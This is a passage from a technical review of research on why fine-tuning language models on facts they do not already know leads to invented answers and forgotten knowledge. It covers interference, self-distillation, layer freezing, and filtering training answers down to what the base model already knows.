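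The experiment did not vary the share of Unknown examples, so it cannot confirm that they do harm. It does show that training on partly known facts also carries some risk. When Qwen2 trained on MaybeKnown questions for 25 epochs, its accuracy fell from a peak of 33.0% to 30.5%, a larger drop than PaLM 2-S showed after 50 epochs. After the first stage, 9% of Qwen2's HighlyKnown facts had also fallen below the MaybeKnown category, compared with 1% of Llama 3's.

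Some facts move between categories by chance. Li and colleagues sorted an untrained model's facts twice and found that about 9% of the HighlyKnown facts became MaybeKnown the second time, though none fell below MaybeKnown. About 5% of the WeaklyKnown and Unknown facts moved up to MaybeKnown. After the first training stage, 11% of Qwen2's facts in those two lower categories had moved up, so chance could account for almost half of the apparent new knowledge.

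### Does the share of unknown facts matter, or where they fall?

Gekhman and colleagues tested only PaLM 2-S, and they say that other models might behave differently. Researchers have since seen the damage in smaller open models. Kaplan and colleagues, who rebuilt the experiment in 2026, interpret it as forgetting.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled what a model knew by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts for 2,000 of these people by further pre-training it on reworded biographies. They used questions about half of the 2,000 as known training examples and questions about the other half for testing. The remaining 1,000 people stayed unknown to the model.

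The baseline model trained on known people for all four kinds of fact. In each variant, the examples for one kind of fact were all about unknown people. After three epochs, using unknown people for death years cut accuracy on that kind of fact from 65.0% to 32.2%, and using them for birth years cut it from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on the other kinds of fact fell by about three points at most. A version with real questions from EntityQuestions showed the same pattern, with an average drop of 37% on the affected kind of question.

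This is a lot of damage for three epochs, given that Unknown examples did almost none to PaLM 2-S at early stopping. The make-up of the training sets may explain the difference. Gekhman and colleagues spread the Unknown examples evenly over all twelve kinds of question, so every set that contained Known examples had Known examples of every kind. When Dang and colleagues replaced only part of one kind of fact with unknown facts, accuracy also fell slowly at first, and dropped sharply only when unknown facts made up most of that kind. When they removed the remaining known examples, damage was severe even with a small number of unknown ones. The overall share of unknown facts can therefore be a poor guide to the risk. A company that fine-tunes a model on the specifications of its new products might have few unknown facts overall, but all of them would be of one kind.

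A model that trains on no known death years also gets no practice in recalling the ones it knows, which could account for part of the drop. Dang and colleagues repeated their main tests on models of up to 32 billion parameters and report that the findings held, but most of the detailed results come from the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### Answers written by a larger model

Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, which is the case Schulman warned about. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested his prediction with two LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Both models answered the same trivia questions, and each model's answers became a training set, with "I don't know" replacing the wrong ones. Wee and Baghdadi then fine-tuned the 7B model once on its own set and once on the 13B model's set. These were the results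 on 17,524 new questions after five epochs:

| Source of the 7B model's training answers | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 7B model itself | 6,614 | 426 | 10,484 | 6% |
| The 13B model | 7,475 | 1,134 | 8,915 | 13% |

Training the 7B model on the 13B model's answers increased its wrong answers after every epoch, by 44% to 234%. Wee and Baghdadi conclude that this confirms the hypothesis, but their design does not isolate the mismatch. The 13B model knew more, so its training set contained fewer "I don't know" answers, and this alone would make the 7B model attempt more questions. Correct answers also increased. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, the 7B model scored higher with the 13B model's answers after epochs 1, 2 and 5, and lower after epochs 3 and 4. A fairer test would give both training sets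 the same number of "I don't know" answers and change only which questions have them, much as Kang and colleagues did with their randomly placed abstentions.

### A recurring figure in financial summaries

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to invent specific details. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model already trained as an assistant, on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing. They then had the original and fine-tuned models summarise 240 passages, half of which contained no absolute amounts. For that half, an automatic check found invented sums of money in 0.8% of the original model's summaries and 96.7% of the fine-tuned model's.

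The fine-tuned model repeated the same sums of money on unrelated passages, with "USD 3.3 billion" appearing in 37% of its outputs. One passage reported that a company's data centre revenue had grown by 142% and gave no amounts, but the model's summary gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion and growth of 13%. A version also trained on financial questions and calculations produced "USD 3.3 billion" in only 2% of its outputs but "USD 1011 million" in half of them.

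These are failures of faithfulness, because the check compares each summary with its passage. Li and Liu did not sort the training facts by what the model knew, so their experiment provides little evidence about the effect of unknown facts. They also did not trace the recurring amounts to particular training examples. Still, the pattern resembles the "blind guess" that Kang and colleagues describe. The model seems to have learned that a financial summary contains revenue and cash flow, and it fills in typical values when the passage lacks them. If the training summaries contained amounts that were missing from their own source passages, the model would learn to do this from training with the standard loss.

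On real company reports that did contain amounts, the check flagged 35% of the original model's summaries, mainly because it mistook correctly copied sums for invented ones. The passages without amounts avoid this problem, so they provide a more reliable comparison. Some of the paper's figures also disagree, with the rate for the version with added calculations given as 98% in the abstract and 90.8% in the results. These errors are far too small to explain the difference between 0.8% and 96.7%. That difference appeared after a single epoch, so choosing the best epoch, as Gekhman and colleagues did, would not have prevented it.

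## Why does learning new facts damage old ones, and can it be prevented?

Kaplan and colleagues treat the loss of old facts as a case of forgetting, a problem researchers have studied since the late 1980s in networks that learn one task after another. They tested three explanations for the loss and tried two remedies drawn from that older work.

They first rebuilt the experiment of Gekhman and colleagues, using Qwen 2.5-1.5B. The questions asked for the country of a place, the capital of a country, and the language or country of origin of a creative work. The training set held 8,000 facts from the SliCK category HighlyKnown and 8,000 from the category Unknown, and the held-out set contained other HighlyKnown facts. In the first one or two epochs the model learned the answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. That accuracy fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown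 facts. A model trained only on the known facts finished at 96%. Accuracy fell somewhat less in Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which finished at 85% to 86% with unknown facts in the training set and 95% to 97% without them.

Accuracy fell more on MaybeKnown facts, which the base model recalled under only some prompts. In the 1.5B model, accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64% to 43%. Training on known facts alone also reduced accuracy, though mainly on WeaklyKnown facts, where the model's accuracy fell from 15–17% to 4–5%.

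### Three explanations and a test with invented towns

One explanation, from Schulman, is that the model learns to always give an answer by copying its training examples. If this is the cause, the damage should depend on how many unknown facts the training set contains, and not on which names appear in them.

Another explanation is that the weights can hold only a limited amount of information, so new facts displace old ones as the model approaches that limit. If so, the damage should grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts of all kinds.

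The third possible explanation is interference. If a model represents similar things in similar ways, a weight change that stores a fact about one town also alters what the model recalls about similar towns. New facts about things unlike any in the model's memory should then do little damage.

To separate these predictions, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and taught a model which country each was in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as `Loc_fcfb46ee`. The researchers assigned each place a real country at random and varied the number of new facts from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The model learned all of them in every condition. With a million name-like places, accuracy on held-out real places fell by 39 points from its peak. With identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every size.

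Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented country names or random labels made little difference. The drop was still 38 to 41 points with a million name-like places and about 4 points with a million identifiers.

Another test, with 10,000 facts, varied the degree of resemblance by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. A language model represents a name as a vector, a long list of numbers. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarities below come from the last layer of the base model, before any fine-tuning.

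| Invented places | Mean similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Names built from real tokens | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues also measured how far the vectors of held-out places drifted during training, using 1 minus the cosine similarity to the original vector in a middle layer. Drift reached about 5% in the first epoch under every condition, while the model was learning the answer format. It stayed there when the new places were labeled with identifiers but rose to about 11% when they had name-like labels.

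These results support interference, but they rule out some alternatives better than others. Limited capacity can't explain the damage here, because the test never came close to filling the model. If there are about 200 possible countries, a million facts carry less than a megabyte of information, while 1.5 billion weights take up about three gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format. Capacity might still matter for a model that already holds about as much as it can.

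Copied behaviour is a poor explanation of forgetting, because the model was trained to answer equally many unknown facts about the name-like places and the identifiers. However, a habit of guessing could spread more readily to names that resemble the training names. The experiment also counts only wrong answers to questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, so it can't show why models invent answers about towns absent from their training data. Kang and colleagues' evidence for a learned habit of guessing still holds, and interference and guessing can occur in the same training run.

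### How a fact about Bergadena can change the answer for Milan

To explain why resemblance matters, Kaplan and colleagues describe the model as an associative memory, a store that returns a value when given a key. The key *k* is the vector for a place, and the value *u* is the vector for its country. The memory is a matrix *W*, the sum of one product for each stored fact:

$$
W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\,k_x^{\top}
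$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the country stored for place *x*. To read the memory, the model multiplies *W* by the key of the place in question and compares the result with every possible answer. The score of answer *y* is

$$
s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x
$$

and the answer with the highest score wins. If the keys were all perpendicular, each place would retrieve only its own country. Keys that overlap retrieve a little of each other's.

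A memory with one fact and two possible answers is enough to show the effect. Let the vector for Italy be (1, 0) and the vector for Greece (0, 1). Let the key for Milan be (1, 0), the key for Bergadena (0.8, 0.6) and the key for the identifier (0.1, 0.995). All these numbers are invented. The memory starts with the single fact that Milan is in Italy:

$$
W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}
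$$

For Milan, Italy scores 1 and Greece scores 0. For Bergadena, Italy scores 0.8 and Greece scores 0, so the memory returns Italy even though it stores no fact about Bergadena.

Now training teaches the memory that Bergadena is in Greece. The softmax formula turns the scores 0.8 and 0 into probabilities of 0.69 for Italy and 0.31 for Greece. One training step on the cross-entropy loss, with learning rate η, changes the matrix by

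$$
\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{\text{target}} - \bar{u})\,k_{\text{new}}^{\top}, \qquad \bar{u} = \sum_y p_y u_y
$$

In the example, *ū* is (0.69, 0.31), so the vector in brackets is (−0.69, 0.69). It pushes Italy down and Greece up. Multiplying Δ*W* by the key for Milan gives the side effect on Milan. For an old place *h*, the score of answer *y* changes by

$$
\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\;\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{target}} - \bar{u}\rangle\;\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_h\rangle
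$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product. One factor depends on the answers and sets the size of the push. The other is the overlap between the new key and the old one, which determines how much of the push reaches the old fact. The overlap is 0.8 for Bergadena and Milan, and 0.1 for the identifier and Milan. With η set to 1, far larger than in real training, a single step has these results:

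| New fact | Push on the new place's scores | Part that reaches Milan | Milan's score for Italy | Milan's score for Greece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergadena is in Greece | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| `Loc_fcfb46ee` is in Greece | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

After learning about Bergadena, the memory puts Milan in Greece. After learning the same thing about the identifier, it still puts Milan in Italy.

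Real training uses much smaller steps and many more facts. The new places belong to different countries, so their pushes on Milan partly cancel, and what remains behaves like a random fluctuation. If *S* is the sum of the squared overlaps between Milan's key and all the new keys, and *d* is the length of the vectors, the chance of forgetting an old fact is roughly

$$
\Pr[\text{forget}] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right)
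$$

where *m* is the lead of the correct answer over its nearest rival before fine-tuning, and *g* falls as its argument rises. Forgetting therefore increases with the number of new facts, their overlap with old ones and the learning rate. A fact with a small lead is easier to lose, which fits the larger drop on partly known facts. The formula for Δ*W* also suggests why the damage levels off. As the probability of the target answer approaches 1, *ū* approaches the target vector and the push disappears.

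Kaplan and colleagues claim only that this account predicts which conditions cause more forgetting, and even that claim needs caution. If the measured similarities of 0.45 for identifiers and 0.71 for name-like places are used as overlaps, a million identifiers would produce a fluctuation about six times as large as 10,000 name-like places. In the experiments, the identifiers caused a loss of about 4 points and the names 10.3. One possible reason is that every vector in the model shares a common component, which raises all the similarities. Pushes along that component would mostly cancel because the new places were spread evenly over the countries. The derivation also assumes that the keys stay fixed during training, but the drift measurements show that the vectors of old places move.

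### Are the old facts erased or only out of reach?

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked how a memory of this kind forms from the start of training. They trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. The model first learned which answers were common overall. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time while its attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, formed the connections needed to link an answer to a name. It learned facts about individuals only after those connections had formed.

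The model started giving confident wrong answers about people absent from its training data at the same time as it acquired knowledge of individuals. It was less confident about these people than about those it had seen, but still overconfident. Similarly, the memory in the example places Bergadena in Italy before any training on Bergadena.

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, well before it had learned much about the new ones. Replay, which mixes old biographies back into the training data, reduced the final loss but didn't prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on people who had appeared only rarely in pre-training didn't cause this collapse, and it raised accuracy on those people from about 50% to nearly 70%. The model's attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse, and a small network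 without attention layers showed the same collapse. Zucchet and colleagues therefore locate most of the damage in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and store the model's facts.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that a sudden collapse in recall can partly reverse. They trained a transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B. For each attribute, such as hometown, the answers for group A came from one half of a list and the answers for group B from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's half. Recall of group A collapsed, then partly returned, although nobody from group A reappeared in the training data. Later it slowly declined again. Training on other people could not have restored erased facts, so the facts that returned must have survived the collapse.

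Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to the component that all keys share. Early in fine-tuning, every new fact pushes towards the same half of the answers, and these pushes add up along the shared component. This shifts every old fact in the same direction, so answers from the other half outscore group A's correct answers. The differences between the old facts remain. Recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales each vector to a fixed length, so a large common shift shrinks the differences between people. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift interferes with their answers too, and further training reduces it. Meanwhile, changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the slow decline.

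Palit and colleagues found the same collapse in OLMo 2 1B, an open model with ordinary pre-training. Recall of old facts recovered during training when the new facts were about invented people with random attributes, but not when they were about real products and their manufacturers. The kind of product partly predicts the kind of manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful for the new facts and training does not undo it. Even in that case, they could restore most of the old facts by removing the single strongest direction from each weight update, though this made the model somewhat worse on the new facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

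This work qualifies the finding that answers hardly matter, because Kaplan and colleagues varied what the answers looked like but kept them evenly spread. In the experiments with groups A and B, an even spread prevented the collapse and left only the slow decline, so the losses Kaplan and colleagues measured probably include a good deal of that slower damage. With name-like places, the similarities between pairs of old places also changed, which would not happen if all the vectors had only shifted together.

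Stored but inaccessible facts are also common in much larger models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the passage that leads up to it in the original article. They count it as known only if the model also answers four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, they ask where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

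GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models when the study appeared, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. When allowed to write out their reasoning before answering, the strongest models recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Smaller models more often had not encoded a fact at all. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model.

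Calderon and colleagues did not compare models before and after fine-tuning, so their results don't show how much of the recall problem fine-tuning caused. Their test is also strict, counting a fact as unknown if the model fails any of the four questions. Still, their results make erasure a poor default explanation for a large model's wrong answers, at least on the fairly prominent facts found in Wikipedia.

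In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions whose training answers included explanations. The model's score on the trivia test TriviaQA fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on general multiple-choice tests barely changed. They then examined 300 trivia questions that the model had got right before fine-tuning and wrong afterwards. Of these failures, 77% came from answers that were too long or in the wrong format. When four solved examples were added to the prompt, the model answered 90% of the 300 correctly.

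Much of that drop is therefore not fabrication. The losses that Kaplan and colleagues report are harder to explain this way, because their models were trained on the same short-answer format as the test, and the version trained only on known facts stayed at 96%.

### Holding the output probabilities steady

If the damage consists of unwanted changes in the scores of old answers, a remedy can penalise those changes directly. Kaplan and colleagues did this with self-distillation. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, saved a copy and called it the teacher. Training then continued on known and unknown facts together, with a second term in the loss that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from the teacher's:

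$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^{(\tau)}_{\text{teacher},t}\,\big\|\,p^{(\tau)}_{\theta,t}\right), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}
$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The sum runs over the *T* tokens of the training text. The weight λ, set to 1, balances the two terms. The temperature τ divides the scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. Kaplan and colleagues used 0.5, which gives more weight to the most likely tokens.

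A model can learn a new fact while staying close to a teacher that doesn't have it, as the mathematics for a single token shows. With λ and τ both at 1, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are the average of the teacher's probabilities and a distribution that gives the target 100%. Suppose the teacher gives Bergadena a 2% chance of being in Greece and a 50% chance of being in Italy. The loss is then lowest at 51% for Greece and 25% for Italy. Greece is now the most probable answer, so the model has learned the fact, but half of the probability is still distributed as the teacher distributes it. Ordinary fine-tuning would keep pushing Greece towards 100%. At a temperature of 0.5 the exact figures differ, but the target still gets at least half of the probability.

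In the experiment with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, self-distillation reduced the loss on held-out facts from about 15 points to about 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts. The penalties on the weights reduced the loss much less. Each row below shows the best setting Kaplan and colleagues found for that method.

| Method | Held-out facts correct | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
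| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay (pulls all weights towards zero) | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on distance from the saved weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (protects weights that seem important) | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA (trains a small set of added weights) | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

The associative memory suggests a reason for the gap. The size of the change Δ*W* depends on the push and the length of the new key, but not on whether that key overlaps with Milan's. For the same push, learning about Bergadena changes the weights as much as learning about the identifier, so a penalty on the size of the change restrains both equally. A stronger penalty protects old facts mainly by blocking new ones. A strong setting of elastic weight consolidation raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the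 new facts. This method normally estimates each weight's importance from the original training data. Kaplan and colleagues had no access to the pre-training text and used a sample of known facts instead, so they did not test the method under its intended conditions.

Two further tests support the idea that forgetting depends on output changes. With self-distillation, the vectors of held-out places drifted by about 5%, the same as with random identifiers, even though the new places had names that looked like real ones. Kaplan and colleagues also applied the penalty to just 76 tokens at each position. Forgetting fell to about 3 points when these were the teacher's most probable tokens, but stayed at about 10, no better than ordinary fine-tuning, when they were random.

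The choice of teacher also matters. A copy saved before any fine-tuning gave the worst results: the model learned new facts more slowly and had the lowest held-out accuracy, probably because the copy had not learned the answer format. After the first epoch, the later a copy was saved, the less it protected old facts, since it already contained some of the damage.

Chen and colleagues applied a similar penalty to 10,000 Wikipedia passages unrelated to the medical training data, with the original model as the teacher. Llama's TriviaQA score rose from 44.0% to 51.6%, recovering about a third of the drop. Training on the same passages with the ordinary loss lowered the score to 32.9%, so the extra text didn't produce the improvement. But the penalty recovered less than half a point on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose score had dropped from 33.0% to 23.3%.

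### Learning the task without the facts

Developers often fine-tune a model to change its format or style and have no wish to add facts. In that case they can freeze part of the network, which means leaving some weights unchanged while training the rest. Kaplan and colleagues trained different parts of Qwen 2.5-1.5B on the same mixture of known and unknown facts:

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Held-out facts correct |
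|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Output matrices of the feed-forward layers | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Input matrices of the feed-forward layers | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| Whole feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Everything | 94.6% | 78.0% |

When only the attention layers were trained, the model still learned the task, answering 94.6% of the known training questions correctly. The table suggests that it kept its old facts because it learned almost no new ones. Held-out accuracy falls steadily as the share of new facts learned rises, regardless of which weights are trained.

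Freezing protects what a model can already recall, but it doesn't teach the model to abstain. After training, the attention-only model answered 99% of the 8,000 unknown questions wrongly, even though it had seen the correct answers in every epoch. A user would call these errors hallucinations, but Kaplan and colleagues don't, because the base model got the same questions wrong.

It is also unclear how much of the attention block a developer can safely train. In an appendix on the larger models, Kaplan and colleagues write that training all the attention weights failed to prevent forgetting, and that it was prevented only when they trained a single attention matrix. Their results for the 1.5B model contradict this: training the whole block gave 93.1%, and training single matrices gave 90.1% to 92.7%. Developers who rely on freezing would need to measure accuracy on held-out facts in their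 own model.

### A test on ordinary instruction data

Lists of isolated facts are unusual training material, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and answers. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B for five epochs and tested it on 229 facts that the base model knew. To check whether it had become a better assistant, they gave it 200 instructions and had Llama 3.3 70B compare its answers with reference answers. The preference rates below come from the fourth epoch and the fact scores from the end of training.

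| Training method | Answers preferred to the reference | Known facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Both remedies left the model knowing more facts than ordinary fine-tuning did, and self-distillation did so without lowering the preference rate for its answers. The differences were small, though. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model lose about six of the 229 facts it could recall at the start, and self-distillation left it with about 13 more facts than ordinary fine-tuning did. The preference rate for the unchanged base model varied by two points between repeated evaluations, so self-distillation's lead over ordinary fine-tuning in preference rate could be noise.

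Kaplan and colleagues report a 7.4-point drop under ordinary fine-tuning, from a peak of 86.9% that the same run reached after its third epoch. If they had stopped the run there, it would have matched or beaten the final fact scores of both remedies, but a developer without a set of known facts to test on would not have known when to stop.

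## Does it help to limit training answers to what the model already knows?

Self-distillation and freezing limit what the model learns from the training answers without changing them. Developers can also edit the answers to contain only facts the base model can already recall. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) call this knowledge-aligned SFT in *Stick to What You Know*. They split each training answer into atomic claims and ignore any claim that the prompt supplies. They call an example aligned if the base model knows all the remaining claims.

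Carefully written human answers often contain information the model doesn't already know. One answer in LIMA, a respected set of human-written training answers, cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" for the statement that glial cells in the brain migrate. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* that a base model is unlikely to know such an obscure reference, and that training on it may encourage the model to make things up confidently elsewhere.

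Every method has to estimate what a model knows, because nobody can read it directly from the weights. SliCK does this for short questions with a single answer, but an ordinary training answer may contain twenty claims in continuous prose. Researchers either let the base model write the answers, hoping that it will use only what it knows, or keep the human answers and estimate which claims the model knows. Both approaches treat each fact as either known or unknown, so a strict filter would discard many partly known facts, which made the best training data in the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues.

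### Letting the base model write the answers

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) began *FLAME* with a pilot study on Llama 2 7B. They showed the base model a few example biographies and had it write new ones, first from memory and then with retrieved documents. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set of biographies, using 500 people for training and 183 others for testing. Claim counts are averages per biography.

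| Who wrote the biographies | FActScore | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model, with documents | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Model fine-tuned on biographies written from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Model fine-tuned on biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |

Training on answers that were 16 points more accurate produced a model that was two points less accurate. A two-point gap on 183 people is weak evidence of harm, but the more accurate answers clearly brought no benefit. Lin and colleagues suggest that the documents supplied facts the model didn't know. The damage was much larger when they used the same two sources for preference training.

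The supervised stage of FLAME applies this lesson to general instruction data. Lin and colleagues took 3,200 prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and had a model judge which ones call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee. The other prompts, such as a request for a story about a pig that goes to the moon, keep their human answers. For each factual prompt, a search tool finds the five most similar prompts in the collection, and the base model uses these and their human answers as examples to write ten new answers. These replace the human answer in training.

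With Llama 2 70B, this raised FActScore on biographies from 44.7% to 49.5%. False claims per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, while correct claims fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. On two other sets of factual prompts, the score rose from 38.6% to 41.4% on one and stayed at about 54% on the other. The model remained as helpful as the ordinarily trained one, judging by GPT-4 Turbo, which preferred its answers in 51.2% of comparisons.

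The base model, shown five example biographies, scored 53.1%. Ordinary SFT therefore lowered the score by about eight points, and FLAME recovered a little over half of them. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a base model and its fine-tuned version, but it is inexact because the base model had biographies to imitate and wrote about 29 claims per person, while the ordinarily trained model wrote 48.

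A model's own answers are a poor record of its knowledge, however. They contain fabrications, which training may reinforce, and they leave out facts the model could have recalled. Becker and colleagues tried to fix the first problem with a method called Evidence Rewrite. The base model writes an answer and then expands it. GPT-4o mini splits the result into claims, checks each against passages from Wikipedia, discards the unsupported ones and writes a new answer from the rest. If too little remains, the training answer becomes a refusal. The method can still count a lucky guess as knowledge, because it accepts any claim that the model wrote and Wikipedia supports.

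### Cutting the claims the model is least sure of

UNIT-cut, the method of Wu and colleagues, starts from the human answers. It scores every claim with a measure called claim-conditioned probability. For each token *x* in the claim, the base model lists the most probable tokens at that position. A second model then judges whether each alternative would preserve the meaning of the text, contradict it or do neither. The score of the token is

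$$
c(x) = \frac{\text{total probability of alternatives with the same meaning}}{\text{total probability of alternatives with the same or a contradictory meaning}}
$$

and the uncertainty of the whole claim is

$$
u(\text{claim}) = 1 - \prod_{x \in \text{claim}} c(x)
$$

Suppose a training answer gives a city's population as "three million". At the word "three", the base model might assign a probability of 0.30 to "three", 0.10 to "3", 0.40 to "two" and 0.20 to "roughly". "Roughly" is excluded because it neither preserves the meaning nor contradicts it. "Three" and "3" preserve the meaning and have 0.40 of the remaining 0.80, so the score is 0.5. If all the other tokens score 1, the claim has an uncertainty of 0.5. The measure is meant to separate uncertainty about a fact from uncertainty about wording.

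UNIT-cut removes the most uncertain quarter of claims, and a language model joins the rest into a new answer. Wu and colleagues chose a quarter for simplicity. Because the share is fixed, the cut can remove known claims when a model knows nearly all the claims in a dataset, or leave unknown ones when it knows very few. The uncertainty measure also suits only independent facts. If a model miscalculates *a* as 3 and then adds 1 to get *b* = 4, the second step may look certain because it follows from the first.

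Wu and colleagues tested the method on LFRQA, a set of long human-written answers in seven fields, including finance and biomedicine. They trained each model for three epochs. They used biographies and WildHalu, a test in which models describe real things, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The figures are for models trained on the full dataset and give the percentage of their claims that a fact-checking procedure found true.

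| Model | Biographies, original answers | Biographies, UNIT-cut | WildHalu, original answers | WildHalu, UNIT-cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2% | 70.5% | 73.8% | 88.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49.6% | 54.4% | 80.6% | 83.1% |

Llama's answers became less informative. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on LIMA and was told to ignore whether the answers were true. Llama's score, which is its win rate plus half its tie rate, fell from 15.6% to 10.0% on biographies. Qwen's score fell from 47.5% to 39.7% on biographies but rose from 39.9% to 45.2% on WildHalu.

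The improvement appeared after only three epochs, although Gekhman and colleagues found almost no harm from unknown facts when training stopped early. The difference may be due to long answers, which also teach a model how much detail to give. A model can learn that habit well before it memorises the details.

### Questioning the base model about each claim

Recall Rewrite, Becker and colleagues' second method, also starts from the human answer, but it tests the base model on the answer's factual claims. GPT-5 mini splits the answer into claims and writes five questions about each factual claim. The base model answers each question twice, and GPT-5 mini judges the replies.

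An invented training example has the prompt "What is the Atomium?" and the answer "The Atomium stands in Brussels. André Waterkeyn designed it for the 1958 World's Fair, and it is 102 metres tall. It is well worth a visit." GPT-5 mini might write the five questions below to test the claim about the Atomium's height.

| Question | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| How tall is the Atomium? | 102 metres (supports) | 110 metres (contradicts) |
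| What height does the Atomium reach, in metres? | 110 (contradicts) | 120 (contradicts) |
| Which Brussels landmark is 102 metres tall? | The Atomium (supports) | The Atomium (supports) |
| How far is the top of the Atomium from the ground? | 98 metres (contradicts) | 102 metres (supports) |
| Is the Atomium taller than 100 metres? | Yes (neither) | Yes (neither) |

The method keeps a claim if at least two questions receive a supporting reply and no more than two receive a contradicting one. A question with one reply of each kind counts toward both totals. Here three questions have a supporting reply, but three also have a contradicting reply, so the method removes the height. The rule requires support from more than one question because some questions, like the third one here, reveal the number, which makes a correct reply weak evidence. It allows up to two contradictions because a vague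 question can draw a reasonable reply that disagrees with the claim.

| Claim | Questions with support | Questions with a contradiction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is in Brussels | 5 | 0 | Keep |
| It dates from the 1958 World's Fair | 4 | 1 | Keep |
| It is 102 metres tall | 3 | 3 | Remove |
| André Waterkeyn designed it | 1 | 2 | Remove |
| It is worth a visit | Not tested | Not tested | Keep |

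The last claim is an opinion and needs no factual knowledge. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the answer: "The Atomium stands in Brussels. It dates from the 1958 World's Fair and is well worth a visit."

The method is designed to remove even true claims if the model doesn't know them. One Open Assistant answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. When asked, Qwen 3 4B answered 27% every time, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the method removed the 85% figure from the training answer.

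Across 3,467 Open Assistant answers, Recall Rewrite removed 8,199 of 39,853 factual claims, or 21%, and turned 302 answers into refusals. The filter wrongly removed some claims, including one that gave 1596 as the year Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania. Nine of ten replies gave the right year, but the filter removed the claim because the questions also asked for the city and three replies named the wrong one. Almost a fifth of the removed claims had no contradicting reply. The rewriting step also made errors, such as refusing a logic puzzle about pizza when the filter had removed nothing from the answer.

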